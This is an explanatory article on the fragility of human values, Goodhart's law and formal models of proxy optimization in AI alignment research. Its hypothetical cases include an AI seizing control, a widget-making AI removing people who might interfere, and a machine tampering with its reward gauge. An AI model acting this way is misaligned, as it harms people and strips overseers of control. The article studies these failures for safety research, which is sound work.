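# Fragility of human values and how far it depends on optimization power

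## What does it mean to say that human values are fragile?

The fragility of human values, or fragility of value, is the claim that a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values would be worth little when judged by the right ones. Its best-known statement is *Value is Fragile* (2009), a blog essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The claim has since become a common premise in arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic, because it implies that a machine steering the future toward goals close to human goals, but not the same, would produce a future of little value.

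### Yudkowsky's statement

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a "goal system with detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. Metamorals are the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. To support this claim, he imagines a mind that has almost all of human value but is missing one piece, and asks what it would do with the universe.

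Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, the human dislike of repeating the same thing. A mind that had every other human value could find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. Another mind might value all the feelings that people enjoy without valuing the things those feelings are about. It would feel that it had made a discovery, found love or helped a friend without having done so. Yudkowsky also imagines an agent that values everything except subjective experience, and so makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He says he is not quite sure this last case is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

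He says that some losses would leave much of value intact, but that more than one kind of loss would be enough on its own to destroy nearly all of it. Summaries often drop the first half of this claim. An example of a harmless error therefore does not refute him. However, the essay does not estimate what share of the errors someone might actually make would be fatal, and an argument about real systems needs that estimate.

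"Worth" here means worth by human standards. Some readers may find this provincial and be happy to leave the future to alien minds with interests of their own. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome a civilization full of beings he could never understand, but that this taste for variety and strangeness is itself a human value, which most possible minds would lack. His stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that always takes whichever action yields the most paperclips. He argues that even boredom is not universal, because wanting novelty for its own sake is a product of human evolution. An agent that maximizes expected utility has to explore its options for a while, but once further exploration no longer helps, it will keep repeating the best option it has found.

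The essay speaks of a "goal system" and does not say that this must be an AI. It could also be humanity as a whole, or people working with AI tools. The thesis is that a good future requires something with human values to steer it. One reason a future without this could be worthless is that a world that is good for people takes matter, energy and space, and most other goals are better served by using these for something else. If nobody with human values influences how these resources are used, little of what people value is likely to remain. This argument assumes actors who can put most of the available resources to their own use, and the essay does not say how powerful they have to be or how hard they have to pursue their goals.

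### Complexity of value

Fragility is distinct from complexity of value, the claim that what people value has no short description, though readers often confuse the two. The Arbital article *complexity of value* treats fragility as one of three propositions that together support a broad complexity thesis. The other two are that human values contain many independent facts and that no simple principle compresses them. Complexity here means algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that would specify something.

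As evidence, the article cites the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. People have often tried to reduce such lists to a single item, usually happiness. A little more freedom does tend to make people a little happier, so freedom can look like a mere means to happiness as long as nobody searches for other means. A powerful agent that cared only about happiness would look for better ones, and might settle on a large number of brains fixed at maximum happiness.

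Human values could be complex without being fragile. Complexity makes mistakes likely when someone tries to write down a goal, while fragility is a matter of how bad those mistakes are. A digital photograph takes a lot of data to describe but is still recognizable after losing one pixel in twenty. A telephone number is only ten digits long, but a call with one wrong digit won't reach the intended person.

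*Complexity of value* illustrates that loss with a hypothetical 1,000-byte exact specification of worthwhile happiness. An AI built on only 950 of those bytes might create 0% of the value, rather than the 95% one would hope for, because the missing part was, say, the requirement that somebody be conscious. Nobody has written such a specification or measured how its value falls as bytes are removed, so the example shows what fragility would look like but is not evidence that human values are fragile. The broad complexity thesis also covers only AIs whose goals are complete when their makers finish them, not systems that keep learning from people what they want.

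### Fragility between any two sets of values

Yudkowsky compared human values with those of an imagined machine, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that little of the reasoning depends on that comparison. In his reconstruction, which he states without mentioning humans or machines, two sets of values can agree well over a limited range of options but diverge when an agent searches much harder over a much larger range. He regards this as an incomplete sketch because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also credits the researcher Katja Grace with the observation that leaving out a value, as in Yudkowsky's examples, is a rather specific way for values to be "slightly different".

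In general form, the claim is that if two value systems, A and B, differ even slightly, a future optimized intensely for A will be low in value according to B. The difference between them is symmetric, so the claim also holds with A and B swapped. A paperclip maximizer would find little to like in a universe of flourishing people, just as people would find little to like in a universe of paperclips. An AI with slightly wrong values might therefore regard a future run by humans as close to worthless, which bears on whether it would have reason to seize control.

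The claim has exceptions when stated this generally. Suppose one agent wants at least one paperclip to exist and another wants as many as possible. The first agent loses nothing if the second gets its way, but the second may lose nearly everything if the first does. People whose ethics centre on preventing suffering are another exception, since a universe of paperclips or bare rock contains no suffering. Fragility is therefore at most a tendency among value systems, and for some pairs it fails to hold in one direction or both.

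Whether value is fragile is a separate question from whether different minds would come to share the same values on reflection, meaning after enough time and information to settle what they endorse and resolve their contradictions. If nearly everyone would end up with the same values, people would have little to fear from one another's ideal futures, even if value is extremely fragile. If their values would still differ, fragility determines how bad one person's ideal future would be by another's values.

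Anyone who accepts both also has reason to worry about other people's values. Carlsmith says that some of his own friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences inside a machine, both of which Yudkowsky uses to illustrate a ruined future. If the friends would still hold these values after reflection, then from Yudkowsky's point of view they are roughly like paperclip maximizers. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want the least suffering. The two groups share most of their habits of thought and would agree about many everyday choices, but with unlimited power one would fill the universe with bliss and the other might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share track through the city and end in opposite suburbs.

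A person's own values also shift a little over the years, after a book or a love affair, so a strict believer in fragility would have to distrust their future self as well as other people. Carlsmith does not recommend this conclusion, and he thinks a great many people, given such power, would produce a far better outcome than a universe of paperclips. The conclusion could be avoided if human values converge on reflection, but he calls that a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining that any single agent becomes dictator of everything and then optimizes without limit. People have never had identical values, and they can live together partly because checks and balances keep any one of them from gaining absolute power.

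Others take the same consequence as a reason to doubt the premise. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* argues that such reasoning would condemn ordinary cultural change, since distant descendants will also want different things. Some defenders of the AI worry answer that machine values could change faster. The essay replies that culture already changes values quickly and that the number of years a change takes should matter little. A reader's comment under Carlsmith's essay makes a similar point about population growth, which adds people whose values differ from one's own and yet does not seem to be a disaster for anybody. Both cases count against the idea that a difference in values is ruinous in itself, but less against the thesis as defined above, because neither a new generation nor a larger population is a single agent that reshapes the world to fit one set of preferences. If ordinary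 human differences are tolerable, limited power may be a large part of the reason.

### Fragile to what?

The fragility of value is how much the value of an outcome changes when something at the start changes slightly. It depends on what changes and how the system acts afterwards. The change might be to the written goal of an agent that maximizes it without limit, or to the training of a system that learns its goals from examples. The same flawed goal may do much less damage in an agent that picks at random from the best tenth of its options than in a maximizer. Picking this way is a form of mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without searching for its most extreme fulfilment. Disputes about whether value is fragile often go unresolved because people leave these details out, and two people who agree entirely about human values can give opposite answers because they have different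 systems in mind.

The true objective is what people want, and the proxy is the imperfect stand-in that a system pursues. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure that tracked what people want stops tracking it once somebody optimizes for the measure. For example, the number of calls that call centre staff close each hour is a fair indicator of good service until the centre starts paying them by the count. In the extremal form of the law, the proxy and the true objective agree over ordinary outcomes but diverge at extreme ones.

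The word "slightly" also needs a definition, and a short derivation makes clear why. Write u for the true objective and v for the proxy, and suppose that the two never differ by more than some small amount ε at any outcome whatever. Let x be the outcome that is best by u, and y the outcome that is best by v. Then:

u(y) ≥ v(y) − ε ≥ v(x) − ε ≥ u(x) − 2ε

The outer steps hold because the two functions are never more than ε apart, and the middle step holds because y is the best outcome by v. So even an agent that maximizes the proxy perfectly loses at most 2ε. Value would not be fragile if "slightly wrong" meant wrong by a small amount for every outcome.

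Yudkowsky's cases involve a different kind of closeness. If a long list of human values omits only boredom, it is nearly complete, but a universe that repeats one good experience forever could score very high on it and very low on the full list. A small error in describing values can therefore cause an enormous error in evaluating certain outcomes. Two goals that sound nearly identical to a person may also be far apart in the concepts that a machine has learned, and nobody has a formal measure of distance that matches human intuition. A claim of fragility should therefore specify the kind of error it concerns, and whether actual AI systems make errors of a dangerous kind is an empirical question.

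### Optimization power

The other half of the specification is how the system acts, which depends largely on how powerfully it optimizes. Optimization power is how far an agent can push outcomes towards those it ranks highest. Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure it in a September 2008 blog post, *Optimization*, and developed the idea that October in *Measuring Optimization Power*. To calculate it, we rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, count those that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, and divide by the total. The result, p, is the chance that a random pick would have done at least as well. The optimization power in bits is log₂(1/p).

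Each bit of optimization power halves the size of the target, so an outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, and an outcome in the best 1 in a million scores about 20. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky makes this quantity central to whether a machine is dangerous. A machine that can steer outcomes strongly may do great harm whether or not anybody considers it truly intelligent, and one that can steer them only weakly will do little harm or good.

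The measure has known weaknesses. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the objection that "a million random tries" has no exact meaning until someone has said what the tries are drawn from. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) handles this with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The same post points out that the score depends only on rank, a limitation that matters more for fragility. The second best of three outcomes earns the same number of bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The bits therefore do not measure how much anybody gained or lost, which is what a claim of fragility is about.

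The score also mixes the agent's skill with its circumstances. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world by the presser's standards and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, although both are equally easy to press. The economist Robin Hanson had raised a similar point in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, asking how the quantity differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate raw bits in an arbitrary domain with intelligence, which he defines as efficient optimization across many domains. His account of intelligence therefore avoids the objection, but optimization power still combines things that can vary independently.

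Separating optimization power into search strength, reach and permanence helps clarify the fragility thesis. This division does not come from the works cited here.

Search strength is how reliably an agent finds the highest-ranked option among those available to it. Reach is the range of outcomes its actions can bring about. An agent that finds the best of 1,024 options, spread evenly over the ranking of all possible outcomes, scores about 10 bits. An heir with only two options, one of which is in the best 1,024th of all outcomes, scores at least as much by taking it, even though the heir only has to compare two options. A flawless searcher whose 1,024 options all fall in the lower half of the ranking scores one bit at most. A chess engine is close to this last case because it searches very well but can act only on the board.

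Permanence is how long an agent's choices last before others can correct them. A badly drafted tax rule may last until the next budget, while the extinction of a species lasts forever. The bits measure does not include permanence, because it scores an outcome without accounting for how long it lasts.

The boredom example in *Value is Fragile* assumes maximum search power, reach and permanence. The mind finds the best experience by its own standards, fills all the space it can ever reach with it, and continues until the end of time. With weaker search, it might end up with a less perfect and more varied set of experiences. With less reach, it would be one unusual mind in a world that otherwise went on as before. Yudkowsky warns that lost values will not come back, because "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". This warning depends on permanence in particular, since it holds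 only if nobody who still has those values can undo the mistake.

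## Why can a small error in a goal do great harm?

An agent that pursues an incomplete goal has no reason to protect what the goal leaves out, and it often has a reason to use it up, because most goals draw on the same resources. Suppose the manager of an irrigation scheme is told only to make the harvest as large as possible. A litre of water left in the river adds nothing to the harvest, while a litre on the fields adds a little. A manager who followed the instruction literally would pump until the river ran dry or the crops could use no more, and would kill the fish without any wish to harm them.

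*Of myths and moonshine*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), gives an often-quoted general statement of this mechanism. Russell wrote that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell was responding to *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier thought that the danger lay in actuators, the devices through which software acts on the physical world, and that it hardly mattered whether a teenager, a terrorist or an algorithm was directing a killer drone. Russell's argument concerns what an agent does with its power to act on the world when its goal is incomplete.

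Russell is right to say "often", because some omitted variables are safe. The irrigation manager gains nothing by repainting the farmhouse, and has good reason to maintain the pumps even though the instruction doesn't mention them. A modest goal might also seem safe, since an agent can reach it without changing much else.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* tests that last idea with an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones yield 15, and taking over the world to build widgets yields 10⁶⁰. An AI that maximizes output has a use for the takeover, while one with a target of 15 seems to have none. But suppose its utility is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets made, and chance events disturb production. Its expected utility is then:

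−Var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²

The efficient method brings the second term to zero, but the first term, the variance, remains. The AI can keep shrinking it by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers and removing people who might interfere. A different formula would not help, because any function that peaks at 15 penalizes spread around 15. The argument assumes that the AI keeps pursuing even tiny gains in expected utility. If it stopped once production was steady enough, it could leave its suppliers alone.

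### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Taking resources from omitted goods is one way a proxy can fail. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. In their basic set-up, a regulator cannot act on the true goal G directly, so it accepts only states of the world in which a proxy M exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold means stronger selection.

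Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates will usually be less able than their height suggests. In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, the expected value of the goal is half the proxy score, so a proxy score of 10 corresponds to a goal value of 5 on average, and a score of 20 to a value of 10. High proxy scores overestimate the goal, but selecting harder still helps, and anyone who knows the size of the noise can correct for it with Bayes' rule.

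This mild result depends on the noise having thin tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. As *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out, a normally distributed quantity that is more than 4 standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1% chance of being more than 5 above. A very high score therefore most likely comes from moderate noise combined with moderate real value. With long tails, one enormous error can account for the whole score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal determines whether over-optimizing the measure is merely useless for that goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form).

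In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the world into states unlike those in which people observed the proxy tracking the goal. The proxy may have been too simple from the start. Suppose the goal is x − x³/1,000 and the proxy is x. For positive values of x up to 3, the two differ by less than 1%, and an observer with ordinary instruments would probably never notice the cubic term. The goal peaks at about 12, when x is near 18. By the time x reaches 40, the goal has fallen to −24, while the proxy has kept rising. In other cases, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes beyond some boundary. Wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so a rule that predicts damage from measured wind speed can work in every ordinary gale and fail in a hurricane.

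Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's actions break the link between the proxy and the goal. Wind speed is a good guide to where a windmill will generate power, but building many windmills in one place slows the wind there. If a teacher raises the grades in the register, the measure of learning improves but the students have learned no more than before.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. The standard example is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it.

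The fragility thesis rests mainly on the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which a goal matches human values in every situation people have met but stops matching in the situations a powerful agent would create. The other three variants fit the thesis less well. With thin-tailed noise, the regressional variant leaves an agent short of the best outcome but still better off than if it had not optimized. The adversarial variant needs rivals who game the measure, and the lone mind in Yudkowsky's boredom example has none. The causal variant can do severe harm, for instance if a machine tampers with the gauge that supplies its reward, but the thesis is about an agent whose own values are slightly wrong. Such an agent pursues the proxy itself, so faking a reading of it would achieve nothing.

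*Embedded Agency* also explains why this variant is hard to catch in advance. We can estimate a relationship within the range of past observations by interpolation, but relying on it outside that range requires extrapolation. An optimizer may therefore behave well throughout the familiar range, then change sharply with little or no warning as it becomes more capable.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

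Showing that leaving something out of a goal must eventually do harm requires a model of the trade-offs available to the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built such a model, with a human and a robot, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They describe each state s of the world by L attributes. The human cares about all of them, and the human's utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in each. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible. C also increases in every attribute, so having more of any attribute uses up some of what is available. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ.

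The human cannot change the world directly and cannot list everything that matters. The robot therefore receives a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is less than L. It moves the world along a continuous path of possible states, and in the long run it raises the proxy as high as possible. These are the only assumptions about how the robot works, so the results hold for any method of optimization.

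Theorem 1 shows that if such a path settles at a final point, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its floor there. This holds for any continuous, strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the path could not have ended at that point. This is Russell's remark as a theorem, except that the omitted variables always go to their lowest values, because every attribute in this model uses resources.

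A world with the omitted attributes at their floors need not be a bad one, as the paper acknowledges. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it is. It states that two conditions are equivalent:

- For every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact.
- For every u, every continuous strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is some number B such that, if the floor bₖ is lower than B, optimizing the proxy brings utility down to u or below in the long run.

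A compact set here is one that includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. This means that a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or bad. The condition fails when one good can replace another indefinitely. Suppose utility is A + C and the constraint is A + C ≤ 10. The robot can then raise A to 1,000,000 and lower C to −999,990 while utility stays at 10. Leaving C out of the robot's goal therefore loses no utility, however low C's minimum is. Compactness excludes such cases by requiring that trading one good for another eventually does more harm than good.

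With a low floor, the omitted attribute can get very bad before it stops falling. If a city's planners forget about variety in its parks, the worst result is dull parks, but if they forget about breathable air, everyone could die. Because the number B depends on the level u, the theorem implies that a low enough floor makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. It does not show that any real attribute has such a floor.

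Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify which preferences produce the effect. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained by raising it a little, divided by the resources this uses. The compactness condition holds if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, if resource use never becomes negligible, and if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows. Sensitivity falls under either of two familiar assumptions, that people get less from each extra unit of a good or that each extra unit takes more resources than the last. A robot given an incomplete goal may then help at first, while the goods included in its goal are scarce, and do harm later, once it has taken too many resources from the other goods.

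If the robot instead keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain for the human. This supports the view that diverting resources causes the harm. The requirement is demanding, though, because the robot would have to leave unchanged many things that nobody has listed for it. The paper shows that regular human correction can also prevent the loss, under further assumptions.

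*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) credits this work with formalizing the intuition that omitting some human preferences can be catastrophic when an AI makes optimal use of resources. It adds that neither this work nor the others it reviews directly addresses which models would be informative about extinction. Theorem 2 shows how catastrophe follows from certain assumptions about value and scarcity, so anyone who uses it as a forecast has to defend those assumptions separately.

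### The same error with two kinds of value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Value is A + B + C + D. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is the hardest. The designers choose A + B as the proxy. In the paper's simulation, value rises at first, levels off and then drops, eventually ending below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

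Suppose a service starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system raises A and B together, first by using up the unused resources and then by taking equally from C and D. The table shows the results at each stage for two versions of the true objective, the sum in the paper's example and the product A × B × C × D.

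| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy A + B | Value as a sum | Value as a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 6, 6), the start | 6 | 18 | 324 |
| (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6), no unused resources left | 7.5 | 19.5 | 504 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5), the peak | 10 | 20 | 625 |
| (6.5, 6.5, 2.8, 2.8) | 13 | 18.6 | 327 |
| (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), the end | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

The sensitivities explain why value peaks. At the start, a unit of resources adds twice as much to the sum when used on A as when used on C, because the resources an attribute needs grow with its square and A is half as large. This advantage shrinks as A grows and C falls. It disappears when all four attributes equal 5, and every further transfer from C to A reduces value. The proxy rises steadily from 6 to 14.1 throughout, so an observer who watched only the proxy would see progress and miss the turning point.

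Both versions have the same omission, the same constraint and the same perfectly thorough optimizer. The designers lose 29% of the best achievable value with the sum and all of it with the product. If value is instead the sum of the square roots of the four attributes, they lose 41%.

The harm done by leaving a value out of a goal depends heavily on whether the remaining goods can make up for the missing one. In Yudkowsky's examples, value works something like a product, since he considers any amount of bliss almost worthless if it is the same moment repeated or if nobody is there to feel it. Someone who thinks a universe of repeated bliss is worth 70% of the ideal one treats value more like a sum. Both can accept every theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They disagree about human values, so more mathematics about optimizers will not settle the question.

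### Wrong weights

Leaving an attribute out gives it a weight of zero, which is an extreme error. A more ordinary mistake is to include everything that matters but in the wrong proportions. Suppose there are four equally important goods, value is the sum of their logarithms, and an agent divides a fixed budget among them. The best plan is to spend a quarter of the budget on each. With logarithms, each good's share of spending equals its weight, so an agent with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 would spend 40% of the budget on each of the first two goods and 10% on each of the other two.

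The geometric mean of the four shares is 0.2, where the best plan would give 0.25, so people are exactly as well off as if they had lost 20% of the budget and spent the rest perfectly. That loss is modest for a goal that treats two of the goods as four times as important as the others. If the weights are 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, the loss rises to 72%. The loss grows gradually as the smaller weights shrink and becomes total only when they reach zero, because a good with zero weight gets nothing, the logarithm of its amount goes to minus infinity, and no budget could compensate.

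The 20% loss assumes that the agent's goal correctly represents diminishing returns, with each good mattering less the more of it there is. Suppose instead that the proxy is a plain weighted sum of the amounts, with nearly perfect weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. Spending on the first good then always raises the proxy most, however much of that good there already is, so the agent spends the entire budget on it and people lose everything. An error of one percentage point in the weights, combined with a failure to represent diminishing returns, does as much harm as omitting three of the goods.

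These cases suggest a way to tell in advance which errors are dangerous. Near the best state of the world, the true objective u looks like the top of a hill, and a second-order approximation describes the hill by its curvature. Let dᵢ be the distance moved in the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions, and λᵢ the curvature in that direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of u, supplies both: its eigenvectors are the directions, and its eigenvalues with their signs reversed are the curvatures. Then:

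loss ≈ ½(λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

A step of length 1 from the optimum lowers u by 50 in a direction with curvature 100, but by only 0.005 in a direction with curvature 0.01. A flawed proxy has its best state at a different point from the true optimum. This flaw hardly matters if the agent can move only in directions where u is nearly flat, but if the agent can move in steep directions, even a small displacement can greatly reduce u. On this account, fragility depends on how steeply u falls in the directions where the error leads and the agent is able to move.

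The sketch is valid only near the optimum. In the budget example, it estimates the loss from the 0.4 and 0.1 weights at about 16% of the budget, fairly close to the true 20%. For two weights of zero, it estimates a 39% loss, but the true loss is total. An analysis based on small departures from a good world can therefore badly underestimate the harm from the extreme departures that extremal Goodhart concerns.

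### When optimizing a proxy is harmless

Some proxies are safe to maximize. *All I know is Goodhart*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, considers a true objective equal to twice the number of pieces of metal produced minus the number of genuine nails. A powerful agent that made as many pieces of metal as it could would raise that objective enormously, even though it was optimizing the wrong thing. Few people would consider this a plausible human value. People who worry about Goodhart's law are already assuming something about what the true objective is like.

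Armstrong (2019) tries to state those assumptions in *When Goodharting is optimal*. He imagines a robot that is unsure which of two reward functions is correct. One gives reward for every turn the robot spends in a square on the left, and the other for every turn in a square on the right. If the robot finds the left-hand function even slightly more probable, its best policy is to go left and stay there forever. Someone who cares only about the right-hand square, but doesn't yet know which function the robot will favour, would also approve of this policy, since walking back and forth wastes turns in the middle. They would approve even though the policy looks like a typical Goodhart failure, because a tiny difference in probability has made the other function irrelevant.

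People have reason to object once the rewards have diminishing returns. Armstrong changes the example so that each further turn in a square is worth a little less. The robot's best policy is then to visit both squares infinitely often. He thinks much of the fear of Goodhart's law comes from knowing that human values have diminishing returns while analysing examples in which they do not. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as the ideal one, although a simple sum could rate them equally.

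He concludes that people need not unduly fear Goodhart effects if four conditions hold:

- The agent maximizes a probability-weighted mixture of the candidate reward functions, and does not simply pick the most probable one.
- The ideal function is among the candidates, and the agent does not give it an unduly low probability.
- The agent puts the functions on a common scale, so that an easily satisfied one cannot attract all the effort.
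- If the ideal function has diminishing returns, the learning process represents them.

Armstrong regards the second condition as the hardest to ensure. Human values are probably complicated, and a learning system biased toward simple hypotheses will tend to assign a complicated function a lower probability than a crude one. If the designers provide only a few simple proxies, the ideal function is not among the candidates.

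The fourth condition is also hard to meet. A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* objects that a learner may struggle to infer the exact rate of diminishing returns, and that a wrong rate causes a milder form of the same problem. The candidates with the slowest-diminishing returns would also tend to dominate a mixture. Armstrong replies that one can rescale them, although he says in the post that every standard rescaling method introduces some distortion.

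When the conditions fail, the damage depends on how far the candidate goals conflict. Armstrong describes this with the Pareto boundary, the set of policies where no goal can gain without another losing. A rounded boundary contains compromises that give every goal much of what it could have had, so a small error in the goals' weights changes the result only slightly. If the boundary is flat, a small error can move the agent from one extreme to the other. Goals that only compete for resources are less of a problem than goals that directly oppose each other, such as keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism.

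These conditions concern the goal and how the agent handles uncertainty about it, and they do not require weak optimization. In principle, a very powerful optimizer could be safe despite being unsure what people want, as long as it keeps treating the right answer as a serious possibility.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

All the ruinous errors so far involved giving some good too little weight or none. Adding a little weight to the wrong thing can be just as harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that confuse what a person wants for its own sake with what they want only as a means to something else. In its opening example, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health,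 it should look for healthier ice cream.

The main example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward and usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then enters the means state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can go on to the end state, where it receives a large reward M and returns to the common state. People want the agent to keep repeating this loop, but it can also stay in the means state.

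Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of M/20 for each step in the means state. Let M, the true reward for reaching the end, be 10,000, and let the average wait be 1,000 steps. Going round the loop earns roughly 10 per step in true reward and only slightly more by the proxy, because the agent spends nearly all its time waiting. Staying in the means state earns 500 per step by the proxy, so an agent that maximizes the proxy stays there for good and never reaches the end again. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible in this environment.

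Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes this. The value of a state here is the future reward that a person can expect after reaching it, relative to the average. The theorem covers proxies that blend true reward with value, giving value a share of at least β. However small β is, if M is large enough and the wait long enough, any policy that maximizes the proxy earns −1 per step. But in a particular environment, where M and the wait are fixed, a small enough share does no harm.

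Marklund and colleagues name two features of an environment that make such errors dangerous. Some states have high rewards but the agent cannot visit them often, and others have low rewards but high value and allow frequent visits. They also show how a system that learns from human choices could confuse value with reward. People choose partly with the future in mind, while a common learning method treats each choice as evidence of immediate reward. If people choose according to value, and the method learns only from comparisons between single steps, with unlimited data, it recovers value instead of reward. In the three-state example, this causes the worst possible result even when M is only slightly greater than 1, if the wait is long. The theorem applies only to that example, and they concede that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings. They expect the problem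 to appear more widely but leave the general proof to later work.

The example is consistent with the earlier derivation, in which an agent that maximizes a proxy never more than ε from the truth loses at most 2ε. The proxy is wrong by 501 in the means state, where it shows 500 instead of −1, so the maximum loss is 1,002 per step, and the actual loss is about 11. The error is about fifty times the average reward that even a perfect agent could earn, though it is small next to the prize of 10,000. Its size matters relative to what the agent can actually achieve, so a designer who compared it with the biggest reward in the system would wrongly think it harmless.

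## How strong must the optimization be?

The further a goal is from what people want, the less intensely an agent has to pursue it before the result is worthless to them. Carlsmith points out that a machine making paperclips, the usual example, would produce almost nothing that people value even if it didn't pursue paperclips very intensely. Similarly, people who pursued their own good in a relaxed way would produce very few paperclips. But paperclips are much more than "slightly" different from human values, and Carlsmith worries that constant use of the example makes fragility look more likely than it is.

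Carlsmith suggests thinking instead about an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly distorted concepts of all three. On most everyday requests, it would probably behave much like an AI with the right concepts. Its behaviour might diverge radically only if it searched widely enough to find cases where acting on its distorted concept of honesty differs from being honest, and then pursued extreme versions of them. He thinks the optimization must be somewhat extreme to cause such divergence when the values are fairly close, but he leaves open how extreme, and for which differences in values.

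Carlsmith also questions whether a powerful AI would optimize to extremes. In the standard picture, the AI maximizes a utility function, values each extra unit of resources as much as the last, and cares about the entire future equally. He treats these as separate hypotheses that each need support. An AI that could get 99% of the value available to it from a small stock of resources would want the galaxies only for the last 1%, so it would have much weaker reasons to reshape everything else.

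### Worse than an untrained machine

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to state exactly when strong optimization of a flawed goal must end badly. They study consequentialist objectives, which judge an agent only by outcomes. Deontological objectives judge the actions themselves, as when a developer trains a system to imitate what people do. With a consequentialist objective, a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But because the objective doesn't specify a method, the agent can also use extreme methods that the designer never considered.

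In the model, a true reward between −1 and 1 describes how much the designer likes each outcome, but the agent has only a proxy reward. The agent knows exactly how the environment responds to every policy, or complete way of behaving, and chooses the one with the highest expected proxy reward, so its search is as strong as possible.

The definition of catastrophe depends on two baselines. One is V₀, the best expected true reward that any uninformed policy can achieve, which represents the situation before anyone deploys the AI. An uninformed policy, such as a neural network with random weights, contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by such a network would fall over and lie there. It would be useless but harmless, because causing serious damage takes competence.

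In the other baseline, the agent knows the environment perfectly but pursues an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world into whatever scene scored highest, and people probably couldn't live in it. Marklund and colleagues expect the true reward here to be close to zero, far below V₀. They call performance catastrophic when the expected true reward falls below a threshold T between the two baselines. Since T can be as high as V₀, this can include results only slightly worse than having no AI, and "catastrophic" has its ordinary meaning only if T is well below V₀.

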